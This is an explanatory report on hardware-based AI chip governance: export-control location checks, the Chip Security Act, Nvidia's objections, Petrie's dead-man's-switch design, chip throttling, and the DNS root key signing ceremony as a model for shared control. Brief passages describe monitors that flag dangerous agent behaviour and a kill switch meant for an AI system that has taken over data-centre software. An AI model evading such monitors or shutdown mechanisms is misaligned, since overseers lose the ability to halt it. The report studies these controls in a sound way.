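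CSET estimated that a worldwide location verification system would need between 39 and 500 trusted servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, roughly the price of a few dozen high-end chips. Neither estimate includes the investigators needed to follow up on alarms.

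Ping-based checks have serious limits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. They also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents computing time in Malaysia would not set off an alarm, because the chips really are in Malaysia. Some export-controlled chips also have no trusted execution environment.

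Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET recommends that the government initially accept any method that meets CSET's four criteria, and use inspections to supplement pings.

The March version of the bill is looser than that, because it lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at very short notice for this reason.

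### Would a switch help attackers?

Nvidia's main argument against kill switches is that they make chips less secure, because anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in the mechanism can also stop the chip. Reber's post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use Nvidia processors. Reber also rejects the comparison with features that locate and erase a phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls them and can turn them off.

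The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that it could listen to suspects' calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while preventing the government from recovering the key. This flaw is weak support for Nvidia's argument because it helped users escape surveillance and did not let criminals spy on them. It is better evidence that determined owners may be able to bypass a control built into their own hardware.

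A case from Greece supports Nvidia's position better. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges took over wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had designed for lawful police use, and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A kill switch in AI chips would be an even more attractive target, because an enemy could use it to disable a country's AI data centres during a crisis.

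However, Nvidia is already a single point of failure. Its chips accept firmware, the basic software that controls them, only if the company has signed it. Someone who stole the signing key could make a malicious update that the chips would accept as genuine. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and others used them to disguise malware. The theft supports Nvidia's warning that keys leak, but also shows that customers already accept some of this risk. A kill switch would add to that risk, particularly if it worked without the data centre's operator installing anything.

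The case against location checks is weaker. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that they would connect the trusted execution environment to the outside world, which could expose the data it protects, and that attackers could overload the trusted servers or tamper with signal delays. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that allied countries using the chips would share the risk.

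Dalton's concern about the protected area is serious, since banks and hospitals may rely on it to hide data from their own cloud providers. Engineers would have to limit the new connection to answering pings and test it carefully. An attack on the servers would do less harm. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, the March text requires someone to tell Commerce, after reasonable time for checks and repairs. The attack would therefore cause false reports and wasted work, but the chips would keep running.

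### "Of course we can do this"

The chip industry also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, by then a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review, in an account published on November 12, that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

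Foster's account is one politician's recollection of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass. As Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) notes, it goes further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. But it is plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in. The account also doesn't contradict Reber's post, which attacked kill switches. It mainly weakens the industry association's doubts about feasibility.

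Companies that sell location checks support the bill. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers keep declaring a destination in Southeast Asia and then reshipping to China because exporters have no technical means of checking where the chips are. GeoComply verifies the locations of online gamblers, so it has relevant experience and a clear commercial interest. But smugglers with tens of millions of dollars at stake will try harder than gamblers to fake their location.

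On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool lets customers prove to US export officials what chips they have and where. It is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and estimates a chip's location partly from signal delay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

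Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. It relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the H100 and H200. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not specify what would happen to a cloud provider that refused. It could presumably refuse to sell that provider more chips, using its veto over new supplies to enforce tracking without a kill switch in the hardware.

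### What buyers do when they suspect a switch

A buyer has no practical way to prove that a chip contains no hidden switch. The H20 belongs to a family of chips with about 80 billion transistors each, and Nvidia can change their firmware after the sale. The buyer has to trust both the designer and the government that can give it orders. Nvidia can therefore lose sales to suspicion even if its denial is true.

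Beijing advised against buying the H20, especially for government work. In September 2025 Chinese officials told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips.

Fear of a kill switch may explain only part of this. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, and a security warning gave companies a reason to buy Chinese chips they might otherwise have avoided. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that permission to buy the much better H200 did not appear to change China's push to replace American technology. Yet Beijing has let some H200s in. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that several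 large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. If Beijing were convinced that Washington could turn these chips off, it would probably not let its leading companies depend on them. It may, however, consider the risk tolerable for a shopping website but not for a government ministry.

America's allies have had similar doubts about the F-35 fighter. After the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, rumours spread in Europe that Washington could disable the aircraft remotely. The Pentagon denied that a kill switch existed, but Portugal's defence minister still cited American unpredictability as a reason to reconsider buying the F-35. The aircraft depends on American spare parts and software updates, so even without a kill switch Washington could ground a foreign fleet over time by withholding them.

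In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology industry group ITI applies this worry to chips. ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but warns that a government mandate would make foreign customers suspect growing American control and look for alternatives. ITI has an interest in the outcome because its members sell those customers hardware and cloud services. It is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size is less certain. A European company that distrusts Nvidia can turn to AMD, which is subject to the same American laws, or to Chinese suppliers, which it may trust even less. For now, suspicion is more likely to lead allies to invest in future alternatives than to cancel orders.

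Secrecy would make the suspicion worse. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in the packaging of some AI server shipments, and sometimes inside the servers, to catch smugglers. The devices could not switch off a chip, but an honest customer who found one in a shipment might reasonably wonder what else was hidden in it.

### The defence bill and Foster's next proposal

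With Tim Scott's approval, the Chip Security Act and other chip bills can be attached to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing than one on its own. Dalton complains that this route has cut short the debate over tracking. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had already reported in November that the scandal around Huang was helping the chip bills.

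The Act was not yet law as of December 4. If the defence bill keeps the March timetable and passes this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require location checks or audits, twice as long as the May 2025 version allowed. The study of further mechanisms would be due a year after that deadline, and any requirement based on it might not arrive until late 2030.

Congressman Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, when his party takes control of the House. Under the bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

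## A design for an off-switch built into AI chips

Foster's bill would require AI chips to have an operating licence, which each chip would have to enforce even when its owner has a strong incentive to unlock the chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed enforcing the licence with a hardened security module on each chip. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) has since provided the most detailed circuit design for an off-switch. It spreads the lock across thousands of places on the chip, so that an owner can't defeat it by breaking one part.

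### Why the chip must stop by default

Petrie chose a dead man's switch, named after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes off. The chip runs only while permission keeps arriving, so an owner who blocks all messages stops it. The simplest off-switch would be a message telling the chip to stop, but a smuggler can block that message by running the chip offline in a shielded building at an unknown address. The chip would have no way to detect that an order had been blocked.

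OpenAI now applies a mild version of this principle to its own agents. If a monitor flags dangerous behaviour, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, presents a design for a circuit that disables or slows a chip when a trusted monitor sends it an authenticated message. The cryptographic part takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area and checks the message in about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second. A data centre could use such a circuit against an AI system that had taken over its software, but a regulator could not rely on it against the data centre, because the owner controls the cables and could block the message.

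### One cycle of permission

The authoriser in Petrie's design is the party that decides which chips may run. It keeps a private key, a secret number it can use to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine, but cannot use that key to produce a new one.

Each of the thousands of locks is a small circuit called a security block, and each goes through the same cycle:

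1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and its owner sends them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number and sends back the result, which is the licence.
4. The block uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and belongs to the number it generated. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
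5. Each operation that the block controls lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts that part of the chip.

The random number stops an owner from reusing a licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each needed two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences. However, the chance that a new 128-bit random number would match any of those already used is only about one in 10²⁵.

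The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre could not restart after a blackout without the authoriser. An idle chip that stays switched on keeps its allowance, because the block counts operations, not days. The authoriser therefore has only rough control over how long chips will run after it stops signing.

### Why thousands of blocks

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success. Each block performs a small but necessary job, such as doing part of an addition or routing data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the work they do, then repeat this on every other chip. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a government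 that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal.

The blocks are small enough to make this affordable. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, with roughly four transistors each, and the random-number generator adds as few as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 per block:

40,000 transistors × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of it. Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 a tight budget in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals shows that protection against physical attacks takes extra area, power and design effort. The extra area alone would probably not make the design impractical, since blocks five times as large would still occupy only 2.5% of the chip.

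Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one method could not unlock the whole chip. Some would use signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and others would use no cryptography at all. Each block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, old licences would have revealed at most about half the secret, leaving some 25 unknown bits in each new request. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations of those bits at one guess per second would take just over a year.

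### Firmware licences and slower chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed a version that needs no new hardware. It uses offline licensing, in which the chip checks a licence itself, without a live connection to the authoriser. The licence is a small file that specifies one chip, the licence's own serial number and the number of clock cycles allowed. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip rejects any licence whose serial number is not higher than that of the last one it used.

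Petrie estimated that a firmware update could bring this to existing chips within a year, because Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. The update would be much easier to defeat than thousands of separate blocks, particularly for someone with physical access to the chip. Shutdown could also be slow, because a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for permanently recording used licences. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so a dangerous system might run for 18 days after the authoriser refused to renew.

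In the firmware version, Nvidia is a second key holder, because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. Nvidia, or a government that could give it orders, could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the lock. Nvidia could also remove the lock by accident. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on one model.

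A chip without a licence could shut down or run at reduced capacity, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They point to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that makes customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an AI chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. This would rule out training a frontier model, but an existing dangerous model could keep running slowly.

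Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing chips by adjustable amounts. They simulated Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and restricted parts of its memory system. Shrinking one on-chip memory to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a user's request by 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Delaying that memory's responses mainly slowed the writing instead. All these restrictions took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Six other kinds of computing, including scientific and graphics programs, mostly slowed much less under these restrictions, whereas switching off some of the chip's processing cores slowed nearly everything.

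This could spare a hospital's other software when an AI system misbehaves. But the results come from simulations, and Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware. Petrie worries most about such tampering. An owner can also block a throttling command sent from outside the chip. A designer could prevent this by making the chip slow down whenever its licence expires.

Gradual throttling would also be easier to use as leverage than a shutdown. A 10% slowdown would add about 11 days to a 100-day training run, and the developer might not be able to tell whether an official or a technical fault had caused it.

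### Threats and proposed defences

| Threat | What would happen | Petrie's proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or reused permission | Unapproved chips run | Well-tested signature methods, fresh random numbers and several kinds of block |
| Tampering with finished chips | Some locked chips work again | Thousands of blocks, with each lock right beside the circuit it controls |
| Tampering during design or manufacture | A whole production run may have a faulty lock | Audits of the design and close inspection of sample chips |
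| Stolen signing keys | The thief can approve any chip that uses those keys | Secure storage, several required signatures and different keys for different batches |
| Lost or destroyed keys | Chips that depend on them stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places |
| Broken communication | Approved chips stop when their allowance runs out | Licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback |

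Some of these defences work against each other. A backup protects against loss but gives a thief another copy to steal. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but loss more likely. Longer licences protect customers from a broken cable but also let a dangerous system run for longer.

NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure applies differently to a dead man's switch. Someone who copies the signing key can make chips run but can't make them stop, because the key can only grant permission. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy or seize every copy of the key, or cut the authoriser off from the chips' owners. That is harder than forging a stop order but could do more lasting damage. A design fault in the blocks could also stop approved chips without any attack.

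Data-centre operators may also worry about secrecy, because the chips would send out random-looking data in which stolen information would be easy to hide. Each random number is 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes every time it needed new licences. Petrie gives a figure of about 10 kilobytes, which fits a version with fewer blocks, and accepts that even this may raise fears of leaks from data centres deliberately kept offline.

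### Ansari's feasibility review

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Policy writers had proposed most of them without examining the engineering. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Some received more than one rating because simple versions are closer to working than secure ones.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
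|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software-based location checks, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Off-switches in hardware, secure meters on chips |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Shared cryptographic control of training runs |

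Ansari rated remote disablement as requiring research technically and as speculative politically, because countries that import chips would resist giving so much leverage to the few states that produce them. The ratings rest on one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

Nobody had manufactured Petrie's design or tested it against physical attacks when Ansari published the review in April 2026. *WADJET* (2026) describes a working prototype of a smaller, related design on a reconfigurable chip, where a hardware gate accepts only computing jobs sealed by an authority holding the key. The prototype shows that hardware can enforce this kind of permission, but it depends on the chip keeping its loaded configuration, and it is much simpler than a leading AI chip.

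Ansari expects the off-switch to take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to be in enough chips. The development estimate comes from CNAS, which made it in January 2024 for its own security module and assumed that leading chip companies would work on it seriously. If they started now, the switch would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such a design, but Ansari thinks this concentration could erode by about 2032 or last until about 2036. A late start could therefore make the switch useless as a worldwide control even if the engineering succeeds.

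Older chips would still be a problem after that. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide less than 4% of Nvidia's total after four years. But that share would equal all the Nvidia computing power in existence when the change began, enough to train many models as capable as those of that time.

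Ansari warns lawmakers not to write rules that assume such mechanisms already exist, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Foster's proposal could run into this problem unless it first allowed something like the firmware version.

### Who signs?

Petrie's 2025 paper does not settle who the authoriser would be or how it would make decisions, though it suggests domestic regulators or countries that belong to an international agreement. O'Gara and colleagues likewise call issuing licences "primarily a policy question". In the 2024 proposal, Petrie argued that chipmakers should probably not decide, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, but that they could deliver licences signed by a regulator. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how several groups might govern AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority.

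That authority would be able to halt every chip by doing nothing. Suppose it normally signs enough permission each morning for a million chips to work for one day. If it signed nothing on Tuesday, all the busy chips would stop by Wednesday. In June, Lutnick had to send Anthropic a letter citing legal grounds, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify an incident. The holder of the signing key, however, could blame a backlog unless the law required reasons for a refusal.

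American courts can order a federal agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision. But a two-week delay, quick for most permits, would leave a data centre idle for nearly all of that time. A longer licence of 30 days might give a judge time to hold an emergency hearing, but it would also let a dangerous system run for up to 30 days after the authoriser refused to renew. Sharing the key among several states, which a later section covers, would make it harder for one state to approve chips alone, but would not remove the power to withhold approval.

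The authoriser could also refuse selectively, but it would need the owner's records or a built-in identity number to know whose chips it was stopping, because a purely random number does not identify the chip that produced it. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only specified models or approved tasks. The authoriser could then stop one model without affecting the same company's other work. A careful safety regulator could use this power, but so could an official with a grudge against the model's developer.

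Chips could also stop working because someone forgot to act. In December 2018, software in Ericsson's mobile network equipment stopped working when a digital certificate expired, and up to 32 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. If an American agency held the key to AI chips, a lapse in its funding could have a similar effect unless Congress exempted the staff who signed licences. The funding lapse that shut down the federal government in 2025 lasted 43 days.

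After a lapse like that, the chips would start again as soon as someone signed, but not if the authoriser had lost every copy of its private keys. Petrie's design fixes the public keys in the chip's wiring so that nobody can substitute others, which would also prevent anyone from installing a replacement. A million chips costing $30,000 each, or $30 billion in total, would be permanently unusable even if the authoriser, the owners and the courts all agreed that they should run.

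## The internet's root key: shared control that already works

The job of signing for AI chips could go to a group in which no member can act alone. The internet's domain name system has relied on such a group since 2010. Before anyone can use the key at the top of that system, at least three of seven volunteers normally have to travel to a guarded room in the United States and unlock their safe-deposit boxes.

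### What the root key signs

When someone types in a web address, a resolver, usually a computer run by their internet provider, looks up the matching server in the domain name system (DNS). The search starts from the root zone, a public list of top-level domains such as .com and .ru and the servers responsible for each. Resolvers originally had no way to tell a real answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a later set of extensions, added digital signatures, which each level of the system uses to authenticate the keys of the level below.

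ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, looks after the root through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Two keys protect the root zone. The American company Verisign maintains the list and signs it with one of them. The other, the root key, signs only a short set of public keys that includes Verisign's, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). The people who share control of the root key therefore can't add or delete a domain, but every few months they confirm that Verisign's key is genuine.

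Someone who copied the root key could vouch for a false key and sign a counterfeit list with that false key. Resolvers that check signatures would accept the counterfeit if the attacker could get it to them, for instance by controlling part of a country's network. The attacker could then send a bank's customers to an impostor's server, although browsers separately check a site's certificate.

Losing the root key would cause damage more slowly. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), staff would discover the loss no later than the next signing, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. The staff would publish a temporary key within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it, which leaves one day to spare in the worst case. A resolver that checks signatures would stop working if its operator missed the deadline.

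Planned replacements take much longer. The first was delayed from October 2017 to October 2018 after resolvers sent contradictory signals about which key they had, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). IANA published the present key in January 2025 and switched to it on October 11, 2026. ICANN said the change had gone as planned but that it had heard of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

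### The signing ceremony

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, at two sites: El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A typical one goes like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter.
2. Two staff members, the ceremony administrator and an internal witness, together open the secure room. Two others open the safes. One safe holds the hardware security modules, which store the root key and can destroy it if someone tampers with them. The other holds a set of safe-deposit boxes.
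3. At least three of the site's seven "crypto officers" open their boxes with metal keys they have brought from home, and take out smart cards.
4. Three cards go into a security module one after another. The module, which never connects to a network, then signs the quarter's keys. No signature lasts longer than 21 days.
5. The officers seal their cards in tamper-evident bags and lock them away again.

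IANA broadcasts the ceremony live and publishes the audit footage. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the community representatives, explains that the representatives attend as witnesses as well as key holders, so that the public has reason to trust the system. The system relies less on secrecy than one might expect, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) even prints the PIN for all the smart cards, 11223344.

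Nobody affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may be an officer. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers for each site, with no two at the same site from the same country. The Virginia group includes people from Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff found they could not open one of the safes. Drilling out the lock took about 20 hours over two days, according to Kühne on the website RIPE Labs, and the ceremony started about three days late. Resolvers were unaffected because Verisign already had the signatures it needed for the following weeks.

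Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Domain Incite, a news site about domain names, reported that those assigned to El Segundo lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and on the American east coast. IANA's options, discussed in the mailing-list thread *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, included a ceremony with only US-based officers and one with only staff. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the officers' cards in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

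IANA settled on a compromise in which four officers posted their box keys in sealed bags to different staff members, who stood in for them while the officers watched by video. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, in case another could not take place. IANA's policy is to store such advance signatures and release them to Verisign as they fall due, so for much of that period staff could keep the root running without the officers.

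IANA had also considered drilling open the officers' boxes, as it had done after two representatives resigned, according to its workshop slides (IANA, 2020). This limits the three-of-seven rule, because if five officers at a site refused to attend, staff could drill the boxes, take the cards and enter the published PIN. The officers make it hard for anyone to misuse the key in secret, but they can't stop ICANN from using it openly. That suits a service that should never go down. If an AI off-switch had the same emergency procedure, whoever controlled the building would make the final decision.

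### How to split a secret

The backup copies of the root key have stronger protection. IANA encrypts them and has divided the decryption key into seven shares. Seven other volunteers in different parts of the world each keep one share and must prove once a year that they still have it. Any five shares can rebuild the decryption key.

The best-known method for this is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

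Suppose three people want to share the number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and computes 5 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 8, 11 and 14. The dealer then divides each result by 11 and hands out only the remainders, so the shares are 8, 0 and 3.

If the first and third holders meet, they see the line go from 8 to 3 in two steps. When only remainders count, a fall of 5 is the same as a rise of 6, so the line rises by 3 per step. One step back from 8 gives the secret, 5. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 8. A slope of 3 would make the secret 5, a slope of 4 would make it 4, and so on, so all eleven possible secrets remain equally likely.

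To require five holders, the dealer uses a curve with four random coefficients instead of one. Real systems also use very large numbers. The method protects a secret only until somebody reassembles it, so IANA rebuilds its key inside a security module, where no one can copy it.

### Misuse against obstruction

If k of n holders must agree to an action, any n − k + 1 of them can block it, because the remaining k − 1 are one short of the threshold. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three can block. A higher threshold makes misuse harder but also makes obstruction easier.

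Suppose each of seven holders is independently corrupt with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least five are corrupt is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018, or about 0.02%.

The same method gives the other figures:

| Rule | Corrupt holders needed to misuse the key | Chance of misuse | Corrupt holders needed to block | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 2.6% | 5 | 0.02% |
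| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 0.02% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

IANA requires only three officers for signing because it has to happen every quarter, but five for recovery because it should almost never happen.

The right threshold for an AI off-switch depends on what the holders sign. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three holders can block a decision by refusing to sign. Their refusal can stop every chip if the signatures are for operating licences, or keep a dangerous system running if they are for stop orders.

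### When holders are not independent

These figures are far too low if some holders answer to the same government or employer. Suppose three of the seven live in one country, whose government has a 10% chance of coercing all three, while the other four remain independent. Under the 5-of-7 rule, the chance of a block rises from 2.6% to about 10%, because three refusals are enough to block an action. The chance of misuse rises from 0.02% to about 0.5%, roughly thirtyfold. If one government could coerce all seven, both chances would be 10%, the same as if one person held the whole key.

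IANA's practice statement puts the chance of finding a corrupt group able to use the key at less than one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. But at that rate, the chance that three or more of the seven officers are corrupt is about one in 270, so the estimate depends heavily on the four staff members who must also take part. This is a weakness because all four work for the same organisation, and a single court order or instruction from its management could reach them all.

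The volunteers are spread more widely across countries. Two of the seven recovery holders are from the United States, and it would take three to block a recovery. But ICANN, Verisign and both sites where the key is kept are in the United States, as SWIFT's backup centre was when the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's records.

### The end of US stewardship in 2016

When the root key came into use, the American government had a formal role in running it. Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues (2010), in *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*, wrote that the key's managers followed "the specific requirements of the U.S. Department of Commerce". The department also had to approve each change to the root zone before Verisign made it, so in principle it could have stopped a country from moving its domain to new servers.

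It rarely tried to use this position openly, but in 2005, after conservative groups complained, it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. The domain did not go live until 2011.

Other governments had long resented the arrangement, and their distrust grew after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, described handing over its role as the last step in privatising the domain name system, a goal that three administrations had supported. *18 Years in the Making* (Henderson, 2016) reports that Senator Ted Cruz and others made a last attempt to stop the handover. The contract expired on October 1, 2016, and ICANN has since answered to companies, engineers, civil-society groups and governments.

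The United States gave up a veto that it could hardly have used without driving other countries to set up a rival root. ICANN still has to obey American courts and sanctions law, but the courts have shown restraint too. Two months before the handover, a federal appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran seize the .ir domain, because doing so would have harmed others who relied on the system. The US government had supported ICANN in the case.

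### Ukraine's request in 2022

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. He also wanted Russia to lose its internet addresses. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days, saying that ICANN's agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative (internetnews.me, *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, 2022). He added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" (Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*). RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe, also stayed neutral.

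The seven-person groups played no part in this decision. To delete .ru, IANA and Verisign would have edited the list, and Verisign would then have signed the new version with its own key. The officers could have refused to sign at the next ceremony, but that would eventually have hurt every country equally. ICANN's policies and its view of its own job, rather than threshold cryptography, protected the Russian domains.

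SWIFT had also long presented itself as neutral, but it cut off Russian banks that year because the EU ordered it to. ICANN had received only a request, from a government with no authority over it. The US government did not tell ICANN to comply, so nobody knows whether ICANN would have stayed neutral under an American order.

### What an AI off-switch would lack

A crypto officer gains almost nothing by refusing to sign, because substitutes can step in, staff can drill open the officer's safe deposit box, and the refusal can't be aimed at a particular enemy. Operating licences for AI chips would be far more tempting to withhold. A million chips rented out at $2.50 an hour each bring in $60 million a day, and the people who approve the licences could refuse one country or company while approving everyone else. Anyone able to bribe or threaten enough of those people would have a reason to try.

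It is also easy for the officers to check that the file in front of them is the one Verisign sent, and any competent engineer watching the video can tell whether they got it right. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous enough to stop is much harder, as the June dispute over Fable 5 showed. A shared norm of just following the procedure would not help holders who have to make that judgement, but it might help if they only had to confirm the result of a test that others had agreed on beforehand.

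Much of the root is on American soil, so it is only partly true that no single country controls it. Other countries tolerate this partly because they could leave. The root zone is public, and each resolver's operator chooses which key to trust, so a government that lost confidence in ICANN could copy the zone and have its own internet providers accept a different signature. Russia passed a law in 2019 to prepare a national version of the system. Leaving would be disruptive, but the fact that countries could do it gives ICANN a strong reason not to abuse its position. Owners of chips with Petrie's off-switch could not choose another key, so if they stopped trusting the authoriser they would have to buy new chips.

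## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: chips governed by a group of states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that a group of states could govern together. The chip, flexHEG for short, could prove how its owner had used it, or enforce rules that several governments had agreed on. James Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switch, worked on it with three co-authors. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, which fills three papers.

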